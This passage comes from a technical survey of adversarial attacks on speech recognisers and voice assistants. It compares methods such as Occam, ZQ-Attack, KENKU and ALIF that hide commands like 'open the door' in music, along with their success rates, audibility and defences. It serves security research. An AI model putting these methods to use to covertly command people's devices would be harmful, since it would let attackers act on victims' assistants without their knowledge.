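Biolková and Nguyen tested the predictor on 100 LibriSpeech clips of five to ten words, with a transformer-based recogniser from the open-source SpeechBrain toolkit. After 5,000 queries the average SNR was 29.4 decibels, compared with 29.3 for Sign-OPT, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The predictor's advantage is speed, since about 100 queries were enough for a successful attack with the loosest noise limit. Biolková and Nguyen calculate SNR from the peaks of the two signals instead of their power, so their figures can't be compared with Zheng and colleagues'.

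The method has no obvious targeted version. The network learns from the distance at which noise in each random direction garbles the transcript, and almost any direction does so if the noise is loud enough. But random directions almost never produce a chosen command such as "open the door", so a network trained on them to target that command would have nothing to learn from. An attacker would have to start with directions that point to a recording of the command, as TAINT does.

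### Noise for ship's radio

In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center study software that transcribes radio traffic between ships. An attacker can't know in advance what somebody will say, so the researchers looked for a universal disturbance, a single piece of noise that spoils the transcript of any recording. They didn't try to make the software output a chosen text.

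One attack uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a four-second block of short noise bursts, which repeats to fill a longer recording. The bursts imitate consonants such as "p", "t" and "k", which recognisers often mishear. The fitness of a block is the character error rate it causes across a set of training clips, minus a penalty if it is too loud compared with the speech. A typical run had 100 candidate blocks, 30 generations and ten training clips, or about 30,000 transcriptions. The attacker needs these transcriptions only to create the noise, and can then use it on any number of new recordings.

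The attack counts as successful if more than 20 per cent of the words in a transcript are wrong. On Wav2Vec 2.0, an open recogniser, with noise at up to half the energy of the speech, the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of clips in the best run, and the average word error rate was 50 per cent. Noise evolved on a single clip often worked on others. The attack did even better on a synthetic set of standard maritime phrases, which are more alike than phrases in ordinary speech.

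OpenAI's Whisper held up much better than Wav2Vec, and its results are the clearest experimental sign of the plateau problem. On Wav2Vec, small changes in the noise immediately altered the transcripts, and fitness rose steeply within a few generations. On Whisper, most changes made no difference to the text, and fitness rose slowly. Whisper can also transcribe the same audio differently on different runs, so a block that scored well once might score badly the next time. On average, noise evolved on Wav2Vec, the weaker but more responsive model, damaged Whisper's transcripts more than noise evolved on Whisper itself.

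This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that a robust recogniser helps Occam, because the two searches start from different audio. A robust recogniser keeps transcribing correctly as noise is added to the clean speech in Reif and colleagues' search, and as music is added to the clean command in Occam's.

Reif and colleagues did not attempt a targeted version. They call it an "extremely complex task" if people must still be able to understand the original speech, because the same noise would have to turn every possible message into one chosen sentence.

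### Transcript-only attacks since 2025

Most other recent work is also untargeted. The program in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* adjusts the internal representation of each phoneme in a text-to-speech model, rather than adding noise to a recording, so that the output still sounds like natural speech but the recogniser gets it wrong. It balances the change in the transcript's meaning against the quality of the audio, and it caused errors in 98 per cent of cases. Neither this program nor the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which never queries the recogniser it attacks, has a target text.

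In *Physics‐in‐the‐Loop Evolutionary Adversarial Attack to Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Akagaki, Tajima and Ono (2026) propose another evolutionary search, designed for practical environments, that uses only the final text.

*TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on attacks that transfer between recognisers, argues for studying untargeted attacks because a guarantee against them would also cover targeted ones. A recogniser that kept the correct transcript under every small disturbance could not output an attacker's chosen wrong one. The converse is false, because a recogniser might never output the attacker's sentence and still get most of the words wrong.

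## Replacing the target's distribution with local models and features

An attacker who cannot see the target's output distribution can compute one locally on a different recogniser, called a surrogate. The surrogate provides the information missing from the target's output: a probability for every symbol in every frame, the loss of any phrase, and an exact gradient for every audio sample. The attacker alters a clip until it works on the surrogate, then submits it to the target. The attack succeeds only if the clip transfers, meaning that the target makes the same mistake as the surrogate. Adversarial inputs often transfer between image classifiers, but evidence in 2020 suggested that they did not transfer between speech recognisers.

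### Failed transfer between identical copies

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed and therefore the initial weights. They kept 98 recordings that all nine models transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on them for 1,000 steps, with eleven target phrases such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". The attack produced 17,243 clips that worked on the model used to make them. None of these clips produced its target phrase on another model, even among that model's ten most probable transcripts.

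They then trained more models using the same seed as well, so that the copies shared every setting an attacker could realistically know. Still no clip transferred. They think this is because graphics cards do not carry out a training run in exactly the same way twice, and the small differences give each network slightly different boundaries between transcripts. An attacker would have to predict this randomness, which they consider unrealistic.

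Carlini and Wagner's attack tends to stop soon after a clip starts to work, which might leave the clip too close to the decision boundary to work on another network. Abdullah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with projected gradient descent, which can keep pushing a clip further past the boundary. It produced about 240,000 clips, or about 304,000 counting a phrase that their table lists but omits from the total. None of these transferred. The test was narrower than the totals suggest, since every clip came from the same 98 recordings and a single network design, but the absence of any transfer leaves little doubt about that design.

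Some clips did transfer when the target text was very close to the original. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", the model's second-choice transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When Abdullah and colleagues used the second choice as the target, 6.5 per cent of the quieter clips and 40 per cent of the louder, higher-confidence ones transferred. With the third choice, 3 and 31 per cent did.

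The two-frame recogniser from earlier shows why confidence helps. It outputs "a" once the probability of a passes 0.45. Suppose a second copy of the network gives a probability 0.03 lower for the same audio. A clip that reached 0.46 on the first copy then gets 0.43 on the second, which outputs "b", while a clip that reached 0.60 gets 0.57 and the second copy still outputs "a". For a phrase, the clip needs enough margin on every character.

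The survey found one exception among earlier attacks, CommanderSong, which hides commands in songs by optimising them on Kaldi. Some of its clips also worked on iFlytek's commercial service, though not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek was using a version of the same Kaldi model that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. They reasoned that fine-tuning moves the decision boundaries only a little.

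### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Devil's Whisper (2020) makes the surrogate resemble the target before the attack. According to *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the attacker sends speech to the commercial service, uses the answers as labels to train a local Kaldi model, and then runs a white-box attack on that model. The search for the adversarial clip therefore happens offline.

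Training the surrogate for a set of ten commands takes about five hours and 1,500 queries, whereas Occam needed up to 30,000 queries for each clip. Training takes fewer queries because the surrogate has to agree with the target only on audio that resembles those ten commands. Wu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the command set. An attacker who wants to target a different service has to train another surrogate.

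Zheng and colleagues reran Devil's Whisper on five commercial services and found an average success rate of about 50 per cent. They ran the original method on Google's and Microsoft's services. The other three return only text, so they left out the step that processes confidence scores. The original attack uses these scores but can run without them, which partly explains why surveys disagree about whether it needs them. Because the average combines both versions, it doesn't show how much the scores help.

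The surrogate also goes out of date. According to *ALIF*, *Devil's Whisper* found that clips that had worked on a service stopped working on later versions of it. After an update, the attacker faces another slightly different copy of the target, and the clip has to transfer again.

### NI-Occam and voice assistants

NI-Occam, the companion to Occam, works without querying the target. Zheng and colleagues combine an adversarial attack with model inversion, which uses a network's gradients to reconstruct an input that would produce a given output. Starting from the carrier, NI-Occam uses a local recogniser's gradients to rebuild the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition. The command and the carrier blend together, making them hard for a listener to separate.

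Wu and colleagues see NI-Occam as an improvement on Devil's Whisper. NI-Occam adds randomness at the start of each optimisation step, uses a different optimiser, and produces clips that don't depend on any particular target. The randomness probably helps the clips transfer, because a disturbance that has to work under many small variations is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network.

Zheng and colleagues played the clips through a loudspeaker to Apple Siri, Microsoft Cortana, Google Assistant, iFlytek's assistant and an Amazon Echo. On average, 52 per cent succeeded, at an SNR of 9.65 decibels. Fang, Zhang and colleagues later got similar results in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), with four of ten commands working on Siri and five on Alexa. A success rate of about half is a great improvement on none of 17,243 clips, but the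 disturbance is fairly loud, and without feedback the attacker cannot know in advance which commands will work.

TransAudio, another attack that does not query the target, optimises clips on a single surrogate. Fang and colleagues report that it has a success rate of about 30 per cent, works mainly on systems built like the surrogate, and can change only individual words in the carrier's speech.

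### Four surrogates at once

Fang and colleagues call their attack ZQ-Attack, for "zero query". They reasoned that a disturbance tuned to one network overfits to it, so they tuned theirs to four networks with different designs. ContextNet and Citrinet use convolutions, which are good at picking up local patterns in sound. The other two are Conformer models, which use Transformers to relate distant parts of a recording to each other. All four are small versions with publicly available weights.

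Like Occam, the attack starts with text-to-speech software reading the target command. The program overlays this recording on a song, tries different positions, and looks for the one that lets it turn the command down the furthest while all four surrogates still transcribe it. The clip therefore works on every surrogate before the main optimisation begins. That stage can be written, in simplified form, as

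$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{f} L(x+\delta,\, t;\, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \, |x_i|$$

where the sum runs over the surrogates *f*. For each surrogate, *L* combines three terms: the network's own loss for the target text, a penalty for disturbance that is large relative to the song, and the distance between the acoustic features of the clip and those of the spoken command. The constraint ties the change in each sample to the loudness of the song at that instant, so the disturbance is loudest where the song can best cover it.

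ZQ-Attack visits its four surrogate networks one after another, in an order that it shuffles every round. At each surrogate, it averages the gradients at the current disturbance and at the versions that the previous surrogates have just adjusted. Averaging the four networks' gradients directly would be simplest, but each gradient would not reflect how the disturbance affects the other networks. The attack keeps a clip only if all four surrogates output the target.

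Fang and colleagues tested ZQ-Attack with ten commands of two to four words on the services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. All ten worked on every service, at an average SNR of 21.91 decibels. A second set of 20 commands, including "I have a secret to tell you", also worked on all four. On the first ten commands, Carlini and Wagner's clips failed on every service. Occam's clips always succeeded, but they took 30,000 queries each and had an average SNR of 12.54 decibels, so their perturbations had more than eight times the power of ZQ-Attack's, relative to the carrier.

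So an attacker who never contacted the target produced quieter clips than one who had queried it 30,000 times. Each Occam query shows only whether the target phrase is still in the transcript, while a surrogate's gradient gives the direction in which to change each of the tens of thousands of samples in the clip. If the surrogates are similar enough to the target, their distributions are more useful to the attacker than a very large number of the target's transcripts.

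Fang and colleagues arrived at the 100 per cent success rate by counting a command as a success if at least one of the clips generated for it produced exactly the right text, but an attacker with no access to the target can't tell which clip that will be. For their loudspeaker tests, the researchers made ten clips per command and played each up to three times to Siri and Alexa. Every command had at least one clip that worked, but on average only 6.6 of the ten did, so a clip picked at random would work about two times in three. The average SNR in these tests was 15.77 decibels.

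### Reasons for ZQ-Attack's success

Using several surrogates helps, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The average success rate was 81.25 per cent with one surrogate, 98.75 per cent with two and 100 per cent with four, and the SNR was 5.35 decibels higher with four than with one. Abdullah and colleagues also used one surrogate at a time, yet none of their clips transferred except those aimed at a model's second or third choice.

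The starting point probably accounts for much of the difference. Carlini and Wagner's method starts from silence and builds up a perturbation that only the network supplying the gradients recognises as speech. ZQ-Attack starts with a real recording of the command, which other recognisers can also process because they are all trained on speech. The optimisation then makes the command both quieter and easier to recognise. The carriers also differ, since Abdullah and colleagues had to replace clearly spoken sentences with other sentences, while the songs that Fang and colleagues used interfered less with the command.

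The attack also required more disturbance on weaker recognisers. Fang and colleagues ran it on 16 open models, and all ten commands worked on each of them. The average SNR was about 13 decibels on QuartzNet and 14 on Jasper, two convolutional networks with relatively high error rates, and 20 to 25 decibels on the Conformer models. Within the Whisper family, it rose from 17.9 decibels on the base model to 23.7 on the large one. Fang and colleagues suggest that a better recogniser extracts features more effectively and so picks up a subtler disturbance. The results for Occam showed a similar pattern. The choice of surrogates may also partly explain the high SNRs on the Conformers, since two of the surrogates were smaller Conformers.

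Adversarial clips seldom transfer between recognisers, and defenders had been able to exploit this. MVP-EARS sends each recording to several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree. Even with four recognisers, it did not stop any of ZQ-Attack's ten commands, because clips that transfer produce the same text on all of them. The smoothing that stopped most Occam clips on Alibaba's service also did not stop any of the ten commands on any of the four services.

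### Matching the command's acoustic features

Wu and colleagues went further and did without a surrogate recogniser. Their attack, KENKU, uses only the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, whose four steps they write as

$$\mathrm{MFCC}(x) = C \log\left( B \, \lVert A x \rVert^2 \right)$$

where *A* is the Fourier transform of each frame, *B* the mel filter and *C* the cosine transform. The formula is public and contains nothing that a service provider has trained, so an attacker can compute its gradient on a laptop.

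KENKU starts with a synthetic recording of the command and a carrier such as a song. It adjusts a disturbance added to the carrier to reduce both the size of the disturbance and the distance between the features of the altered carrier and those of the spoken command. If the features matched perfectly, a recogniser that relied on them could not tell the two recordings apart, whatever its network. According to Wu and colleagues, recognisers with other front ends are also exposed, because those front ends either skip some of the steps that compute these features or learn to imitate them.

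The attack still makes a few queries to choose a weight λ, which balances matching the features against keeping the disturbance small. The best value depends on the target, so the program runs a binary search once for each target system, checking transcripts as it goes. Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent on the services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, with each clip made in at most a sixtieth of the time that existing optimisation attacks took.

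KENKU did less well when Fang and colleagues retested it. All ten commands worked on Microsoft's service, nine on OpenAI's, eight on Tencent's and none on Alibaba's, at an average SNR of 12.72 decibels. The researchers suspect Alibaba had updated its recogniser. If so, matching the features did not protect the attack from changes to the network, presumably because the song's own features remain in the clip and the match is never perfect. The features follow human hearing, so a clip that matches the command more closely also tends to sound more like it to people. Most participants in Fang and colleagues' listening test heard speech in KENKU's clips.

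### Searching inside a speech synthesiser

The attack in *ALIF* also works with features, but at a higher level. A speech synthesiser first converts text into linguistic features, a compact set of numbers that represents its content. It then converts these into acoustic features, from which a component called a vocoder produces the waveform. Because a recogniser does roughly the reverse, *ALIF* argues that a synthesiser's linguistic features lie in nearly the same space as the one where a recogniser decides between one text and another.

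ALIF perturbs the linguistic features of the target command, and a synthesiser turns the result into audio. Attacks that add noise to the waveform need many attempts to find noise that has the right effect, because the recogniser's own compression removes much of it. People hear ALIF's audio as something like stuttering, while the recogniser still produces the command.

On four commercial services, the attack succeeded in at least 95.8 per cent of cases on average, using about 35 queries per clip and sometimes only one. The reported 97.7 per cent reduction in queries corresponds to a baseline of 1,500, the number needed by the most query-efficient earlier attacks. A version for playback through a loudspeaker succeeded in 81.3 per cent of cases. Its reported 73.3 per cent reduction implies about 400 queries if the baseline is the same.

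ALIF's clips also held up better when services changed their models. According to the ALIF paper, fine-tuning moves the boundaries between transcripts, and adding noise to a waveform often leaves a clip only just past the boundary of the target transcript. Disturbing the linguistic features gives the attacker more control over how far a clip sits from the boundary. This is the same problem as transfer between two copies of DeepSpeech, except that the copies here are one service before and after an update.

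ALIF achieves this without a carrier. Its output would not count as clean by the survey's standard, since nobody would mistake it for ordinary speech or music. It most closely resembles older attacks that distort a command into noise. The researchers suggest that an attacker might use the stuttering audio as the soundtrack of an online video, where viewers would blame a bad connection while the automatic subtitles displayed the attacker's text.

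### Untargeted transfer in 2026

Three papers from 2026 look at whether clips that merely cause errors transfer between current recognisers, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attacker hears the first few seconds of a sentence and has to prepare a disturbance for the next three seconds before hearing them. A language model predicts the coming words, and a generator trained on one recogniser uses the prediction and the sound so far to produce a disturbance at an SNR of 20 decibels. On wav2vec 2.0, the CTC model used to train the generator, the word error rate rose from 2 per cent to as much as 35.6 per cent. The same disturbances raised the error rate of HuBERT, another CTC model, to 11.3 per cent on average and 19 per cent at most. Disturbances from a generator trained on HuBERT raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 to 8.4 per cent on average. Even a fixed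 noise pattern trained on wav2vec 2.0, which did not depend on the speech, raised HuBERT's error rate to 8.5 per cent.

None of this carried over to the small Whisper model, whose error rate barely changed under any of the four attacks. In the three seconds that the attacks targeted, its median error rate was zero in every test. The attacks differed in which surrogate they used, whether the generator received a prediction or the actual words, and whether the noise depended on the speech at all. Since they all failed in the same way, the researchers attribute the failure to Whisper's design. Besides the decoder's use of context, they note that Whisper takes in a spectrogram, while the two surrogates process the raw waveform, and that it considers thirty seconds of audio at once, so the clean speech before and after the disturbance still helps it.

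In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the researchers used the small Whisper model itself as the surrogate. They converted the speech into the features of WavLM, a network that learned from unlabelled speech, altered those features by up to 10 per cent rather than adding noise to the waveform, and used a vocoder to turn them back into audio. They optimised the changes to lower the probability that Whisper assigned to the correct transcript.

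The resulting clips produced a word error rate of 75 per cent on the surrogate, 53 per cent on the large Whisper model, and about 40 per cent on CTC versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The same processing without the attack objective produced an error rate of only 6.6 per cent, so the processing alone does not explain the errors. Most of the tested attacks that add noise to the waveform transferred poorly to the CTC models. This attack may have transferred better because WavLM's features describe sounds at roughly the level of phonemes, which any recogniser has to distinguish.

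*TransferBreaker* reports the strongest transfer, in attacks on models that organisations fine-tune from public ones and keep private. The researchers made adversarial clips on four public models, two of them from the Whisper family, and tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. At an SNR of at least 27 decibels, the clips raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned models from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. The same clips caused an average error rate of 136 per cent on the public models, so the rate was about a third lower after fine-tuning. (The rate can pass 100 per cent because a recogniser can add words that nobody spoke.) The models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

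Their proposed defence continues training the private model on clips made to attack the public one. This reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent on clean speech. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to the public model, using other data, and attack the resulting surrogate. In the six cases the researchers compared directly, this raised the error rate of the defended models to between 37 and 49 per cent.

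| Source | Surrogate and target | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | One DeepSpeech model to another with the same settings | Chosen phrase | 0 of 17,243 clips |
| Fang and colleagues | Four small models to four commercial services | Chosen phrase, starting from a spoken recording | All ten commands on each service |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT | Any error | Error rate from 2% to 11.3% on average |
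| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT to small Whisper | Any error | Error rate from about 4% to at most 4.6% on average |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Small Whisper to large Whisper | Any error | Error rate of 53% |
| *TransferBreaker* | Public models to fine-tuned versions | Any error | Error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% |

### How surrogate, architecture and goal affect transfer

The relationship between the surrogate and the target explains many of the results in the table. A fine-tuned model starts from the public model's weights and keeps most of its weaknesses. The DeepSpeech copies shared a design, a dataset and a seed, but their weights came from separate training runs. Shared weights seem to matter more than a shared design, which fits Abdullah and colleagues' guess about CommanderSong and iFlytek. This also means that an operator who builds a service on a public model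 gives attackers a good ready-made surrogate.

Architecture matters most when the surrogate and target share no weights. *Hearing the Unspoken* trained its attacks to disrupt a CTC model's frame-by-frame decisions. HuBERT decides the same way from the same kind of input, but Whisper does not. Yet ZQ-Attack, which had no encoder-decoder among its surrogates, succeeded with every command on all the Whisper models that Fang and colleagues tried. The decoder that protects Whisper from scattered errors probably helps this attack, because "turn off the light" is a plausible sentence and the clip contains evidence for it.

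The sharpest contrast, between the zero in the first row and the large error rates further down, arises because a targeted attack needs every change to transfer, while an untargeted one needs only some of them. Suppose a clip changes 18 characters of the surrogate's transcript, and each change has a 70 per cent chance of also appearing on the target, independently of the others. The target then outputs the attacker's exact phrase only 0.16 per cent of the time, but on average about 13 of the 18 characters are still wrong, which ruins the transcript. Real errors are not independent, but the two goals still differ in this way.

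The same distinction reconciles two findings about fine-tuning. According to *ALIF*, a targeted clip may stop working once the provider fine-tunes its model, but in *TransferBreaker* the untargeted clips remained destructive even after long fine-tuning. A clip that fails to produce the attacker's sentence can still prevent the recogniser from transcribing the speaker's words.

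## What the success figures measure

Occam, TAINT, KENKU and ZQ-Attack all report success rates of 100 per cent against commercial services. But the 2020 claim was about clean attacks that produce a chosen sentence using only transcripts. A success rate measures only part of this, and it depends on which phrases the researchers tried, how many attempts they allowed and what they counted as a success.

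### Two to seven words

Taori and colleagues used pairs of random words, but most later papers use stock commands, which are often longer but far more predictable. Zheng and colleagues chose ten, including "call my wife" and "make it warmer", and both Wu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues reused the same ten. This makes the papers easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence for 100 per cent success comes from the same few phrases.

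*ALIF* used different targets. Two of its twelve main ones, "I can't take it anymore" and "darn it", are not commands, and the longest is "send a message to my mom". In the table below, the longest exact match for an attacker without access to scores is the seven-word "I have a secret to tell you", from Fang and colleagues' second set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used targets of up to nine words, but their attack relied on DeepSpeech's logits.

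Even an attack that starts from a recording of the whole phrase has to keep every word intelligible to the machine. If each word independently survives the masking 97 per cent of the time, a five-word command comes out exactly right 86 per cent of the time and a fifteen-word sentence 63 per cent of the time. The attacker could raise these rates by leaving the speech louder, but people would then hear more of it.

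### What counts as a hit

Wu et al. and Fang et al. both count a clip as a failure if its transcript contains any wrong word, but they count a command as a success if even one of its clips works.

*ALIF* made ten clips per command and kept the best. The average of about 35 queries seems to be per clip, in which case a command would take about 350. The success rate of 95.8 per cent comes from the best of seven settings, and the average over all seven is 91 per cent. The version that makes only one query per clip succeeded in a third of cases. Five of the ten clips that worked on Microsoft's speech service also worked on its subtitling service, as did five of eleven at iFlytek.

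With voice assistants, the attacker can also play a clip more than once. Zheng and colleagues allowed NI-Occam three plays per clip, from about 15 centimetres away. When they allowed up to 30, the success rate rose to 70 per cent, with no improvement after 17 plays. Anyone in the room would probably have noticed the attack by then. The success rate fell to 20 per cent on Siri and the Amazon Echo at 50 centimetres in a noisy café. KENKU's fell from 60 per cent at 10 centimetres to 17 per cent at a metre.

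Success rates also depend on the kind of target. When Wu and colleagues sent NI-Occam's clips to five cloud services as files, 24 per cent worked, less than half the attack's success rate on voice assistants.

### Ten clips at a time

Ten successes in ten attempts are limited evidence that an attack is reliable. An attack with a true success rate of 74 per cent would succeed in all ten about one time in twenty. To have the same chance of succeeding in 60 out of 60, it would need a true rate of 95 per cent. The evidence for KENKU is stronger because Wu and colleagues also tested it on 60 commands with fixed settings, and on average 98.7 per cent worked across the five services.

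Running the same ten commands on five devices doesn't give fifty independent results. In Zheng and colleagues' test of NI-Occam, "call my wife", "play music" and "turn off the light" worked on all five assistants, while "make it warmer" and "take a picture" failed on all five.

Occam can't fail once the service understands the synthetic voice, so a small sample makes its average SNR uncertain rather than its success rate. Across the 60 phrases that Zheng and colleagues tried on Alibaba's service, the SNR had a standard deviation of about 6.4 decibels, so an average over ten phrases could easily be off by 2 decibels. Many of the published differences in SNR between attacks are about that size.

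### Mixing the command into the song

Most attacks that don't use scores start from a recording of the target phrase or imitate one. The finished clip may therefore still contain a faint copy of the command, and the recogniser may simply be transcribing it.

As a control, Zheng and colleagues tested what they call the superposition attack. They added the spoken command to the song at an SNR of 7 decibels, without optimisation, and played the result to the five assistants. Ten of 50 attempts succeeded. NI-Occam succeeded in 26 of 50 with a quieter disturbance, at 9.65 decibels, so its optimisation clearly has an effect. On Siri, however, the plain mixture worked for five commands and NI-Occam for six. Almost all of NI-Occam's advantage came from the other four assistants, where it succeeded 20 times and the plain mixture five times.

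All 37 volunteers noticed talking in the mixture, and 84 to 88 per cent of answers, depending on the assistant, identified the command after one play. The paper's text states that all the volunteers could recognise the command, but its table gives 100 per cent only for hearing talking. The volunteers heard only clips that had fooled an assistant, so the figures for three of the five assistants come from a single clip each.

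The control covers only voice assistants. A plain mixture sent as a file to a cloud service would probably succeed more often, since playing it through a loudspeaker in a room degrades the sound.

### Listening studies

In three papers, people listened to these clips and classified them as normal audio, noisy audio or audio with talking in it. Those who heard talking wrote down the words. The table gives the percentage of answers that identified the command after two plays. An empty cell means the study did not include the attack.

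| Clips | Zheng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues, laptop speaker | Fang and colleagues, headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 87–95 | | | |
| Occam | 15 | | 36 | 55 |
| Devil's Whisper | 14 | 3 | | |
| NI-Occam | 6–14 | 0.6 | | |
| KENKU | | 3 | 64 | 70 |
| ZQ-Attack | | | 4 | 23 |

KENKU's commands were almost unrecognisable to Wu and colleagues' listeners, but Fang and colleagues' listeners recognised about two-thirds of them. Neither loudness nor language explains the difference. The average SNRs were similar, at 12.04 and 12.72 decibels. Wu and colleagues recruited native English speakers, 50 for each clip, and Fang and colleagues recruited 38 people who were proficient in English.

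Listening conditions may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who presumably listened on whatever equipment they had, while Fang and colleagues specified the equipment. Fang and colleagues also made their own KENKU clips, and a different balance between matching the command's features and hiding the disturbance could have made the speech clearer. Their headphone figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the same people had already heard every clip through the speaker.

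Each paper's own attack also got the highest share of "normal" answers in its own study. The researchers chose the rival clips and had more practice with their own method, so a retest by a competitor is useful evidence even if it is biased the other way. Occam's recognition rate was 15 per cent in its creators' study, but 36 and 55 per cent in Fang and colleagues'. The clips in the first study had also taken 200,000 queries each, compared with 30,000 for Occam's published SNRs on most services.

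The studies also defined recognition differently. Zheng and colleagues required listeners to identify more than half of the content, while Wu and colleagues accepted different wording if the meaning was the same. All the listeners knew that some clips might contain talking. A person overhearing a song in a café would not expect that, so recognition rates in daily life could be lower.

But listeners can notice something wrong with a clip without making out the words. In Fang and colleagues' study, listeners using the laptop speaker called 93 per cent of the untouched songs normal, but only 13 per cent of ZQ-Attack's clips. They described most of ZQ-Attack's other clips as noisy. With headphones, 46 per cent of answers reported talking in clips from ZQ-Attack, the least conspicuous of the three attacks in the study.

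### Why SNR misleads

Within a single attack, SNR is a fair guide to how noticeable the hidden command is. Zheng and colleagues played Occam clips at six SNRs to 30 volunteers. At 16 decibels, 26 per cent of answers reported talking and 4 per cent identified the command after two plays. These figures rose to 59 and 17 per cent at 12 decibels, and to 95 and 44 per cent at 6 decibels.

SNR is a poor guide to how recognisable the commands are when comparing different attacks. Occam's clips at 6 decibels were only about half as recognisable as the plain mixture at 7. After one play, about 6 per cent of answers identified the command in NI-Occam's clips, which averaged 9.65 decibels, compared with 26 per cent for Occam's clips at 10 decibels. People are good at picking speech out of music, so recognition depends on how much the disturbance resembles speech, while SNR measures only its power.

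SNR also averages over the whole clip. If a command lasts *t* seconds, the carrier lasts *T* seconds at a steady loudness, and the disturbance is silent outside the command, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{clip}} = \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{command}} + 10 \log_{10} \frac{T}{t}$$

A two-second command that is as loud as the song has an SNR of 0 decibels while it plays, but 7 decibels when measured over a ten-second clip. The attacker can raise the SNR further just by using a longer stretch of the song.

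How noticeable a command is also depends on its words. Fang and colleagues found that "open the door" was the easiest command to notice and "send a text" the hardest, possibly because vowels carry more energy than consonants. Wu and colleagues ran their listening study because they consider SNR potentially unreliable. Their table gives Devil's Whisper and NI-Occam the same SNRs that Zheng and colleagues had published, 9.23 and 9.65 decibels, although the success rates differ. They probably copied these SNRs, in which case the values were not measured on the clips that their listeners heard.

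### The targeted attacks side by side

The table covers the attacks aimed at a chosen phrase, with the plain mixture for comparison. A dash means there is no comparable SNR. Success rates are for files sent straight to the recogniser unless marked otherwise.

| Attack | Read from the target | Starting audio | Target length | Queries | Success | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, Taori and colleagues | Logits | Speech | 2 random words | Up to about 300,000 | 35 of 100 | About 9, estimated from correlation |
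| Selective gradient estimation | Output probabilities | Speech or song | 2–5 words in retest | About 100,000 | 98%; 19 of 30 in retest | About 18 in retest |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Logits | Speech | 2–9 words | Up to 300,000 | 98–99% | – |
| Evolution by edit distance, Khare and colleagues | Transcript | Speech | From 2 words to one more than the original | Up to 50 generations | No exact-match rate | – |
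| Devil's Whisper | Transcript, with optional confidence scores | Song | 10 fixed commands | About 1,500 per ten commands | 54% and 70% in retests | 9.2 |
| Occam, Zheng and colleagues | Transcript | Spoken command mixed with song | 2–5 words | 30,000; 10,000 on Google | 10 of 10 on five services; 60 of 60 on one | 14.4; 17.3 |
| TAINT | Transcript, over a call | Spoken command in background noise | 2–5 words plus wake word | Up to 1,500 | 10 of 10 on four services | 10.5–16.7 |
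| PhantomSound | Transcript | User's own command plus speech snippets | 2–3 words, one of them changed | About 1,500 | 68% | – |
| KENKU, Wu and colleagues | Transcript, to set one weight | Song, moved towards the command's features | 2–5 words | A few per service | 10 of 10 on five services; 27 of 40 in retest | 12.0; 12.7 in retest |
| ALIF, from *ALIF* | Transcript | Distorted synthetic command, no carrier | 2–6 words | About 35 per clip | 91% on average over settings | – |
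| TransAudio | Nothing | Speech | Single words changed | 0 | About 30% | – |
| NI-Occam, Zheng and colleagues | Nothing | Song | 2–5 words | 0 | 52% over the air; 24% as files | 9.65 |
| ZQ-Attack, Fang and colleagues | Nothing | Spoken command mixed with song | 2–7 words | 0 | 10 of 10 and 20 of 20 on four services | 21.9 on the first ten |
| Plain mixture, Zheng and colleagues | Nothing | Spoken command mixed with song | 2–5 words | 0 | 10 of 50 over the air | 7.0 |

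### Is the gap closed?

Occam has the strongest claim to have closed the gap, since it searches on the target system itself and uses only its transcripts. People can sometimes hear the command in its clips, but that is little reason to reject it if Devil's Whisper counts as a clean attack, as it did in the 2020 survey. In Zheng and colleagues' study, listeners recognised commands in the two attacks' clips about equally often, and they took 38 per cent of Occam's clips for normal audio, against 17 per cent for Devil's Whisper.

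The opposing argument is that Occam doesn't have to find the sentence, because text-to-speech software supplies it. The two attacks in the table that use the target's transcripts to search for their text, PhantomSound and the one by Khare and colleagues, have much weaker results. ZQ-Attack makes the command least audible, but it uses no output from the target, so it can't show that transcripts are enough to guide a search.

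The evidence better supports the narrower reading, that transcript-only attackers can reliably produce short, familiar commands, in clips that often sound noisy or contain audible speech. A convincing test of the broader claim would use ordinary sentences of perhaps fifteen words, send a plain mixture at the same SNR to the same services for comparison, and include listeners who had no reason to expect a hidden voice.

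## Withholding scores and limiting queries as defences

In 2021, Zheng and colleagues attacked five commercial speech services, of which only Google's and Microsoft's returned a confidence score with the transcript. They argued that a provider could easily stop the other black-box attacks of the time by hiding its scores, which they thought had almost no value to ordinary customers. Hiding scores would have stopped those attacks, but customers do use the scores, and several later attacks work without them.

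### Attacks that depend on scores

The three attacks on DeepSpeech that use the CTC loss to guide their search cannot run on a service that returns only text, and neither can the word-level searches that rank clips by class probability.

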